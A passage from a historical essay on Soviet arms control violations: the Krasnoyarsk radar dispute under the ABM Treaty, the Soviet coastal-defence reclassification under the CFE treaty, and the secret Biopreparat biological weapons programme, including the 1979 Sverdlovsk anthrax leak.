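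The Soviet military also reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the navy as coastal defence troops. Moscow then claimed that their equipment, along with that of the naval infantry, did not count under the CFE treaty because the negotiations had excluded naval forces. The treaty counted land weapons in the area by type, and its list of exceptions did not include these units. All the other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, which would have let any army escape the limits by renaming its divisions. Moscow would have violated the treaty if it had acted on this reading once the treaty was in force.

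Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow agreed, on 14 June 1991, to offset the naval units' equipment with equal cuts elsewhere. Moscow also made a political pledge, going further than the treaty required, to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals.

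## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983-1989

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction in the Siberian forest north of Krasnoyarsk. Construction had begun several years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Soviet officials could not hide ten-storey buildings for long, so they gave a false account of the buildings' purpose.

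### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty barred each side from building a missile defence of its whole country, and several of its rules dealt with radars. Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as Nitze and Timbie quote it in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum to the US secretary of state.

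The location mattered because a national defence needs large radars for battle management, which means tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors at them. A radar deep inside the country, facing across it, could track warheads on the way to their targets. A radar on the coast facing out to sea cannot track them once they have passed, and an attacker can easily destroy it early. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explained that large radars also take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. An illegal one could therefore be the first sign that a country was preparing a national defence, and each side was counting on several years' warning.

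A statement agreed alongside the treaty set further limits on large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains the American instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty and lists five permitted uses. A government could build such a radar in an authorised missile-defence area, at a test range, for early warning on the edge of the country, to track objects in space, or to verify treaties. The rules did not restrict where a space-tracking radar could be built.

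### The space-tracking story

The radar stood near the village of Abalakovo, about 760 kilometres from the nearest border by the CIA's 1984 measurement. It faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. When American officials asked about it in 1983, the Soviet side replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal.

The Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking satellites was partly true. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that it would certainly have tracked satellites, as Soviet planners expected their early-warning radars to do. But it was the same type as the radars at Pechora and Gabala, which were plainly for early warning, and he concludes that it was also an early-warning radar.

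The American instructions set out further objections. The antenna's tilt suited it to watching the horizon, where attacking missiles would first appear, rather than higher parts of the sky. The radar could not have observed spacecraft launched from Soviet ranges as they entered orbit or landed, and it would have missed the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, in California. It could have tracked some satellites in higher orbits, but they would rarely have crossed its field of view, and other Soviet radars were better placed to follow them. However, its field of view matched a large gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

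The radar's poor fit with space tracking was only suggestive, since governments sometimes build badly designed radars. Its match with the gap and its resemblance to known early-warning radars were much harder to explain away. Some American arms control supporters were still unsure in March 1984, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote of "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose". Paul Warnke, who had been President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, later testified to Congress that the radar was a violation.

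### Why the radar was inland

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to extend its early-warning network, according to Podvig. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet participants in arms control policy, later said that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff had the decisive influence on the choice of site, and that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Krasnoyarsk*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had a brutal climate and lacked infrastructure.

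Savel'yev and Detinov wrote after the Cold War and may have preferred an innocent motive, but American analysts had independently reached the same explanation. The CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986), a study kept secret until 2000, found that the radar closed the last gap in the early-warning network. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman 2010), the study dates from June 1986 and explained the choice of site as a way to save money by building near existing transport. The Pentagon also said in its 1986 public booklet *Soviet Military Power* that the radar would close the gap, so the administration was not hiding the early-warning role from the public.

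Russia's later choice of site also fits this explanation. After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the treaty no longer restricted where Russia could build, but Russia again chose an inland site for an early-warning radar, in the same district. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) describes satellite pictures showing that the new radar was nearly finished by 2014.

The radar's location violated the treaty even though it saved money. Article VI(b) restricted where early-warning radars could be built, so the CIA's relatively reassuring finding that the radar was for early warning confirmed the violation. Soviet planners seem to have understood the problem when they chose the site. Podvig writes that they hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance station. If so, the false description was already part of the plan before the Americans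 found the radar.

### Was it part of a national missile defence?

The Reagan administration argued that the radar, together with other Soviet work on radars and anti-aircraft missiles, suggested that Moscow might be preparing a defence of its whole territory. Twenty senators made the case against the radar in a 1988 letter to Reagan. They said it would have about ten times the power of each radar planned in 1969 for an American national defence, and that it stood near important missile bases. They also calculated that placing it inland had reduced Soviet warning time by at least six minutes, which would be strange if its purpose was warning.

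The lost minutes of warning are the senators' best point, but a desire to save money would explain them. Podvig's history shows that Soviet planners were willing to accept an imperfect warning system as long as it could detect a massive attack. He also considers the gap in radar coverage a minor risk, because only missiles from some American submarines in the Pacific could have come through it, and those missiles were unsuited to a disarming first strike.

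The radar was also poorly designed for battle management. According to Podvig, it used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres, while the radar that controlled Moscow's missile defence used about a centimetre. Long waves are good for detecting distant objects but locate them less precisely, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere can easily blind a radar that uses them. The building had ordinary windows, an outside power supply and no blast protection. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported similar doubts inside American intelligence, although a CIA officer had told Congress that the radar's tracking data could be used "to feed an ABM system".

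An early-warning radar could therefore have helped a national defence, but it would not have been enough to control one. The American concern about lost warning time was still reasonable. If the ABM Treaty had collapsed, the Soviet Union would already have had a large inland radar, and the United States would have lost some of the years of notice the treaty was supposed to provide.

### What Moscow knew

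In a November 1986 speech, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official whose papers are now at the Hoover Institution, prepared a reference note on the speech for his superiors. Katayev (1986) wrote on 24 December that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inwards to cover missile threats from the north-east. He added that the Americans had received many explanations about space and were disputing them.

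Katayev's note shows that a well-placed official knew the truth and could write it down without apparent difficulty, but not who read it. A memorandum of 21 November 1987, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, reached the top of the government. Its six signatories included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Viktor Chebrikov.

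In the memorandum, the ministers discussed how to trade the radar without saying outright that it was illegal. They suggested stopping work for more than a year if Washington took similar steps over its radars in Britain and agreed to talks on the American radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both governments promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They then dismissed "all other" American accusations as contrary to reality, which suggests that they considered the Krasnoyarsk charge better founded.

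### The visit and the offers

In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Mikhail Gorbachev, brought members of Congress, journalists and an American scientist to the radar. That February the Central Committee had rejected his proposal for a similar visit to a laser test site. Hoffman reports that the visitors to the radar took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video without interference. They saw empty, unfinished buildings. They could judge the quality of the construction and its vulnerability to attack, but not what equipment the Soviet military would have installed.

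On 23 October Gorbachev told George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* had suggested in 1985 that Moscow might halt the work shortly before completion and use the radar as a bargaining chip. The buildings were still years from operation, but Soviet officials did keep trying to get something in return for them.

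| Date | Soviet offer | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | The United States would give up modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain |
| October 1987 | Stop construction for a year | The buildings would remain |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the equipment | The United States would keep to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty; the buildings would remain |
| 24 August 1988 | Restrict the radar to space tracking and let Americans check | The radar would remain |
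| 30 August 1988 | Operate the radar jointly with the United States | The radar would remain |
| September 1988 | Hand it to an international space research centre | The buildings would remain |
| May 1989 | Dismantle it completely, according to reports | The United States would keep to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty |
| September 1989 | Dismantle it completely | None |

The two August offers came in private conversations in Geneva during the five-yearly review of the treaty. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet foreign ministry official, told William Burns, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. According to the White House messages in the *Editorial Note* on the review in Foreign Relations of the United States, Karpov suggested limiting the radar's beam with baffles and said the Soviet Union might have to destroy the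 radar. He asked that, if Moscow gave way, the Americans not "rub its nose in it". On 30 August he said that he had no authority to promise destruction and that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed it.

Karpov may have exaggerated the opposition to improve his bargaining position, though Shevardnadze later mentioned complaints that Soviet interests were being forgotten. Burns would accept nothing short of the radar's destruction. The review ended on 31 August without agreement, and the US delegation declared that new strategic arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood.

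### The threat to declare a material breach

The United States had publicly called the radar a violation since 1984. Calling it a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, would have been a larger step because international law would then have allowed the United States to suspend all or part of the treaty.

In July 1988, Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a material breach of the treaty. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a memorandum from national security adviser Colin Powell with papers by his staff, records the arguments on both sides. Supporters argued that an administration that would not act on such a clear case could hardly expect its successors to act on doubtful ones. Opponents replied that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing could make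 the United States look weak and encourage Congress to restrict Reagan's own missile defence programme.

The Pentagon's civilian leaders, the CIA and Burns's agency supported declaring a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, partly because they thought the Soviet Union could build a national defence relatively quickly if the treaty ended. Reagan chose to raise the possibility of a declaration at the review and have the Pentagon study responses. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time to declare a material breach, according to another *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

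The more effective threat was to withhold START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Gorbachev wanted. The United States could do this without giving up any protection under the ABM Treaty. The outgoing Reagan administration told its successor it had made clear to Moscow that there would be no START treaty until the radar was dismantled, and President George H. W. Bush's government kept demanding dismantlement without concessions.

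In September 1988 Shultz and Shevardnadze had also begun to discuss what dismantlement would involve. Nitze and Timbie proposed that it remove any early-warning capability and restore the years of notice the treaty had provided. Moscow would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but could keep the power supply and other support structures.

### Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow responded by accusing the United States over its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England, where it was replacing old radars with phased arrays. The six Soviet ministers argued in 1987 that Article VI forbade such radars outside a party's own territory. *Reagan’s brolly; Gorbachev’s Galoshes*, a newspaper article of January 1986, reported that Soviet spokesmen had objected in particular to the full-circle coverage planned at Fylingdales.

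The American reply depended on the words "in the future" in Article VI(b). Radars had stood at both sites before 1972, and the treaty did not forbid modernising them. On this reading, replacing a radar at an existing site was not a new deployment. The US instructions also cited a Soviet claim to a similar right to modernise its own early-warning radars.

This interpretation was defensible, but the treaty did not explicitly say that permission for an old radar covered a much more capable replacement. At Fylingdales the old radars were also due to remain until after the new one was working, so the "replacement" looked rather like new construction. The Soviet charge was therefore a serious legal objection, much stronger than the space-tracking story. The two cases still differed, because Washington openly described its radars as early-warning radars and both governments had known about the sites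 when they signed the treaty. In any case, a breach at Fylingdales would not have excused one at Krasnoyarsk.

### Shevardnadze's admission

In September 1989 Shevardnadze met James Baker, Shultz's successor, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to Arms Control Wonk, he told Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money, and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the station was as big as an Egyptian pyramid and had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty".

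The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* reports that he also said the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the station, and implied that the military had misled it. Another Los Angeles Times report of the speech, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, quotes him as saying the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters".

The military may well have given Shevardnadze the cover story when he became foreign minister in 1985, but that cannot explain the delay until 1989. Katayev had acknowledged the breach in December 1986, and Shevardnadze signed the plan to trade the radar eleven months later, which is why Hoffman calls his claim dubious. The memorandum alone does not prove that he knew every technical detail, but by August 1988 his ministry was telling the Americans that the radar was in the wrong place. In September he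 proposed that experts identify which parts of the site were incompatible with the treaty. So for at least a year before his speech, he was negotiating over a violation he understood. "The leadership" had also included Ustinov, a Politburo member, when the government approved the site in 1979.

### Why Moscow gave way

The link to START best explains why the Soviet Union agreed to destroy the radar. Powell's staff had noted in July 1988 that Soviet officials were hinting they would dismantle it as part of a new strategic arms treaty. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling it would open the way to that agreement, save the ABM Treaty and strengthen the Soviet case against the American radars. By the autumn of 1989 two American administrations had refused to make concessions in return for the radar's removal, so the Soviet Union had little to gain by keeping it.

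Public pressure made the American position more credible. In 1987 the House of Representatives voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, to support the finding that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, rejected the Soviet explanation in print, so Moscow could not expect a future administration friendlier to arms control to drop the matter. Washington could campaign publicly because satellites had photographed the radar, whereas it pursued its suspicions about biological weapons largely in private.

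Public accusations had begun in January 1984, and for the next three years Soviet officials kept giving the space-tracking explanation. Neither the accusations nor the link to START required Shevardnadze to confess to his parliament. His government could have demolished the radar as a goodwill gesture while maintaining that it was legal, and Karpov's request in Geneva suggests that officials had wanted to avoid humiliation.

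The public admission owed more to political change in Moscow. Shevardnadze made it in the Supreme Soviet's first foreign policy report of this kind in more than fifty years, and he used the radar to argue that legislators should help oversee defence decisions. In the same speech he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, which Soviet leaders had also decided on in 1979. In both cases he put most of the blame on earlier leaders and the military. The Soviet Union also lost little by giving up the radar, since it had never operated and the gap it was meant to close posed little danger.

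## Biopreparat and the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972-1989

Unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, a biological weapons plant has few outward signs of its purpose. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson (2025) points out that the same kinds of fermenter can produce medicines, dairy goods or germs for weapons, and that being inside the building makes it only slightly easier to tell which. The Soviet Union took advantage of this to run the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party to the treaty that banned such weapons.

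### A treaty without inspectors

Until the late 1960s diplomats dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain, which had already given up its biological weapons without announcing it, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons and submitted a draft in July 1969. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers then agreed on the final text.

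The British draft of the convention banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. Washington had given up its own biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, so it probably cared less about verifying this ban than it would have if it had valued them.

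The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not ban research. Members may study dangerous germs to make vaccines, and the early stages of weapons research look much the same, which made a violation easier to explain away. Complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in February 1975, it declared that it "does not possess any" biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, quotes the declaration in slides published by CISSM. Soviet scientists had begun work on such weapons in 1928 and had long since developed them from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The armed forces destroyed their stockpile only between 1989 and 1991.

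### Why Moscow expanded the programme

According to CISSM's summary, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, date the decree and Biopreparat's founding to 1973. In Smithson's account, which reconciles most of these dates, a 1971 decree started the new programme and a 1973 decree set up Biopreparat to carry it out.

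Because the main files are closed, historians have reconstructed Soviet motives largely from the accounts of Biopreparat scientists, who did not have access to high-level decisions. Most of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed said that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, did the most to win political support for the program.

Ovchinnikov wanted to revive Soviet biology. From the 1930s until 1964, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and Soviet laboratories were far behind when Western scientists learned to cut and join genes. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country's defence required the new techniques. Former colleagues credit him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas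 acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. Zilinskas's account of the letter comes from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, who had not read it but had heard about its contents from friends at the Academy of Sciences.

Ovchinnikov's need for money does more to explain his proposal than the military's decision to accept it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had his own reasons to support him. Some officers in the Defence Ministry thought biological weapons added little to nuclear ones, and the high command had considered closing the programme. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a new argument for keeping it.

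The American renunciation also created an opportunity, because if the United States had really stopped, the Soviet Union could develop weapons that no other country had or was preparing to resist. Zilinskas thinks that the General Staff, which believed the United States was ahead in strategic forces, would have welcomed a surprise weapon. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and it is unclear how Soviet commanders meant to use this one. Many of the scientists interviewed thought the target was China. Leitenberg's slides report that the Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic about the new programme and partly continued with its older methods. They also raise the possibility that the programme grew without any serious plan for using the weapons.

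Another explanation is that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were due to become cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, but according to Leitenberg's slides, they never presented evidence.

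Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the United States had ended its biological weapons program, though they may not have told their subordinates. Some Soviet officials also knew that their own government's accusations could be false, since Central Committee documents from 1953 explain that Soviet charges of American germ warfare in Korea were fraudulent. Disbelief in the American renunciation therefore probably did more to motivate the scientists than to bring about the decision, although Smirnov could have used it to win over doubtful generals.

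### The American disinformation

American intelligence had given Moscow a reason to doubt Nixon. In 1964, according to Leitenberg's slides, the FBI and the US Army were running Operation Shocker, which fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical weapons, including some documents on botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. A related effort on biological weapons lasted from about 1965 until mid-1971. It used several channels, including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States. It initially aimed to mislead Moscow about which germs the Americans had chosen for weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the operation added the false claim that the United States was keeping a secret offensive programme.

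The FBI described the operation to a group of officials in mid-1971. One of them alerted the National Security Council, and the operation ended that summer. It is not known whether the agents sent Moscow a final message to explain away what they had said before. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

The timing is the best reason to think the disinformation mattered. The false claim reached Soviet intelligence between late 1969 and mid-1971, when officials in Moscow were considering the expansion. Polyakov's service also reported to the General Staff, which had the main say over new weapons. Earlier disinformation may have had an effect too. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff on a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which reviewed evidence of a successful American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations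 to match it. The United States did have a large programme at the time. Garthoff found a reference to the decree in an archive index but could not obtain the text, so outside researchers cannot tell whether false reports contributed to it.

The evidence against an effect is mainly the lack of any known mention of the disinformation. According to Leitenberg's slides, it does not appear in any available Politburo document or in any account of Ovchinnikov's memorandum or the Central Committee's decision, and none of the former participants he asked had heard of it. This is weak evidence, because intelligence officers would have concealed a source like Polyakov and most of the files are closed. But a spy's report of a secret American programme would have suited Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, so one might expect their colleagues to remember some mention of it.

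Leitenberg and Zilinskas nevertheless call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the programme, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They suggest that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held, which seems a fair limit on its influence. The United States was also making an unusually large sacrifice to offer reassurance by destroying its weapons in front of the press, and the operation undermined that reassurance because American agents were telling Moscow that the work continued.

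### Who did the work

The programme combined a military organisation with several civilian ones. The staff figures in the table are Smithson's approximate numbers.

| Organisation | Part in the programme | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry (15th Directorate) | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk; an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea | 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Nearly 40 research institutes and factories, many of which also made medicines or veterinary products | 30,000 |
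| Ministry of Agriculture | Six facilities working on diseases of livestock and crops | 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | About a dozen institutes, including anti-plague centres, that looked for suitable germs | No figure |
| Academy of Sciences | Research at four or five institutes | No figure |

Despite its civilian status, Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate, which also supplied most of its staff. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, oversaw Biopreparat's projects. This arrangement gave the military access to good civilian scientists and to equipment that a pharmaceutical company could order without attracting attention.

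Smithson puts the total staff at about 65,000, while Alibek and Handelman say "more than sixty thousand" at the peak in the late 1980s. Smithson relies heavily on their book, so the two figures are not independent. Any total also depends on who is counted, because many of these people worked on medicines, maintenance or basic research and did not know they belonged to a weapons programme.

### What the staff were told

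The legend that staff heard depended on their level of access. Leitenberg's slides describe three levels at Biopreparat:

- The open legend was that an institute did civilian work. About 15 per cent of the work really was civilian, partly to support this story.
- The closed legend, for staff with more access, was that the institute developed defences against biological attack.
- Staff at the highest level learned that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

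Smithson counts four levels, because she separates people who had an overview of the offensive work from those who knew about particular weapons.

Two KGB departments in every Biopreparat institute kept the records and controlled all communications. Alibek carried one identity document that described him as a civilian and another that gave his army rank. On his first night at Omutninsk, a plant that officially made pesticides, his commanding officer reprimanded him for arriving in uniform.

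Some people saw through the cover stories. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. Smithson reports that newcomers found it odd that they could not talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Anyone who suspected the truth had no safe way to ask about it.

Accounts differ on whether staff knew about the treaty. According to Leitenberg's slides, scientists at the military institutes knew of it and heard that the United States was breaking it, while Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them. Alibek remembers a KGB officer telling him in 1975 that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons, but that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. Alibek was an army officer posted to Biopreparat, which may explain why he was told. When *Pravda* announced that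 the treaty had come into force, it left out the first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks.

### Weapons and mobilisation plants

The researchers tried to make known pathogens harder to treat, harder to identify and better able to survive outside the body, and to combine features of different pathogens. Accounts differ on how much of this work reached the arsenal. According to Leitenberg's slides, the military stockpiled only older agents without genetic changes, and the new ones were tested and ready by 1990, shortly before the programme lost its funding. Smithson writes that Soviet plants produced about two tonnes of antibiotic-resistant plague a year.

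The government also kept mobilisation plants, factories that could switch to weapons production if war threatened. In peacetime they could make pesticides or medicines, or stand partly idle. Smithson calculates that one building at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. The CIA and the Pentagon thought that Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union produced each year, but Americans who visited Stepnogorsk after the Cold War confirmed that its capacity was very large.

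Mobilisation capacity made the programme harder to detect. A country that can fill its weapons within weeks does not need a large stockpile, so even a surprise inspection might find only a factory that seemed too big for its declared products. This capacity is also evidence of intent, since a country is unlikely to build such plants for research alone.

Alibek's best-known claim is that the Soviet Union planned to put disease agents on the SS-18, its largest intercontinental missile. He says that at a meeting in Moscow in early 1988, a general told him the leadership had decided to do this and asked how long it would take to prepare the missiles. Smithson repeats the claim. Leitenberg rejects it in his slides, noting that Alibek did not mention the SS-18 in his debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe the system existed. He accepts only one relevant intercontinental missile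 test, with an older SS-11 in the 1970s, and says that work on an SS-18 version began in that decade but stalled. According to the 2012 history, nobody ever completed or tested such a system.

Both accounts could be partly true. The meeting could have taken place, since it dealt with plans and production times rather than a finished weapon. But it does not show that the Soviet Union could have attacked American cities with germ-carrying SS-18s. The better-established means of delivery were bombs and spray tanks on medium-range bombers.

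### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The city had a military microbiology institute known as Compound 19. Local doctors confirmed the disease on 11 April. Smithson, citing a 1980 American intelligence report, writes that about ten days after the accident an epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was to blame.

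The authorities then acted as if the meat story were true. Posters warned people against uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city from the south. Medical teams vaccinated about 80 per cent of 59,000 eligible residents. Fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which fitted the meat story less well. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

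Reports of the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 reached the Western press in early 1980, and the US government began to protest. Soviet journals published articles that year attributing the outbreak to contaminated meat from sick livestock. This explanation was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it in April 1979.

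Soviet officials later presented the meat story abroad. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986 he was instead invited to Moscow to talk to four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them gave formal presentations in the United States in 1988. They reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Pyotr Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister in 1979, also presented the meat story at the treaty's meeting in Geneva and in the United States. According to Zilinskas, he had earlier helped run the military's biological defence work.

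Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended the American meetings found the Soviet doctors' case plausible but thought it needed more evidence. At least some of the doctors may have believed what they said. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four from the Moscow talks, had treated the victims and later joined Meselson's team.

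### The map and the wind

Meselson's team finally worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. Without the hospital records, they used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, interviews with relatives and notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions higher estimates of the deaths, about 105 from witnesses and as many as a thousand from an article.

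The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in the south of the city, but nine had done neither. Five of those nine had attended military reserve classes in the first week of April at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home every evening. If they caught the disease there, they must have caught it during the day that week.

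The researchers then mapped where each patient had probably been during the day that week. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners and people on holiday at home. Sixty of the 66 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

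Weather records from the city's airport placed the release on 2 April, when the wind blew along this line from early morning until evening. It seldom blew that way again that month, and the first people and animals fell ill two or three days after the release. Contaminated meat would not have produced a pattern that followed the wind. The local pathologists had also found that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them.

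A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the compound. The team replied that a cloud widens as it travels, so people farther away each receive a smaller dose but more of them are exposed. They calculated that the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, while the total dose across its whole width fell only by a factor of four.

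The study left some things unexplained, such as why no patient was younger than 24. The amount released is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many spores it takes to kill a person. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. Smithson gives about 100 grams and attributes the release to workers who failed to replace a ventilation filter.

Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. They prove that the anthrax came from the compound, but not that the institute was making weapons. Military officials said the institute had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allowed. The evidence for a violation comes mainly from people who worked in the programme. Zilinskas describes the source of the leak as a weapons production plant and says the military moved its work to Stepnogorsk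 after the accident.

### The declarations agreed in 1986

In September 1986, at a conference in Geneva to review the treaty, members agreed to exchange information every year about their most secure biological laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They also agreed to encourage contacts between scientists and the publication of research. Governments hoped that these measures would reduce suspicion, but nobody had the right to check the information.

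According to Leitenberg's slides, the Soviet Union declared throughout Gorbachev's time in office that it had only a defensive programme. By Alibek's account, Biopreparat was developing about one new biological weapon a year in that period. The Soviet Union therefore told other treaty members much the same story it told its own middle-ranking staff in the closed legend. Zilinskas notes that offensive and defensive work often went on in the same institutes. A government could therefore list a laboratory and accurately describe its vaccine research while concealing its offensive purpose.

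### Did membership help?

Most of the concealment did not depend on the treaty. Civilian cover, secret clearances and KGB control would have hidden the programme from outsiders even if the Soviet Union had never signed. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 history says that American intelligence on the Soviet programme was also poor before 1972. Soviet membership of the treaty therefore cannot explain why analysts saw so little.

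After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union could no longer use its biological weapons openly as a deterrent. Zilinskas writes that officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Some of this secrecy would have been unnecessary if the country had stayed outside the treaty.

Staying outside the Biological Weapons Convention would have aroused suspicion, especially after the United States and Britain had given up their biological weapons. Joining avoided this and placed almost no constraint on Moscow, since there were no inspections. The Soviet Union also became one of the treaty's three depositary governments, which receive and keep its official documents. When the United States complained about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet foreign ministry could reply that the Americans were harming the treaty.

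Membership of the convention therefore gave the Soviet Union some diplomatic protection without stopping its weapons programme. The extent of that protection is difficult to measure, since American officials suspected a violation from 1980 onwards and said so. The 1986 declarations probably added little, because they let Moscow repeat its denial but gave a government that already doubted it no new reason to believe it.

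## What Gorbachev and Yeltsin knew and controlled, 1985-1996

In September 1986, Soviet diplomats in Geneva agreed to exchange declarations about biological laboratories. Two months later, the Politburo was discussing the biological weapons that the Soviet declarations would omit, which party documents called "special problems". According to Milton Leitenberg's CISSM slides, the Politburo had to discuss the subject because a treaty banning chemical weapons, then under negotiation, was likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants.

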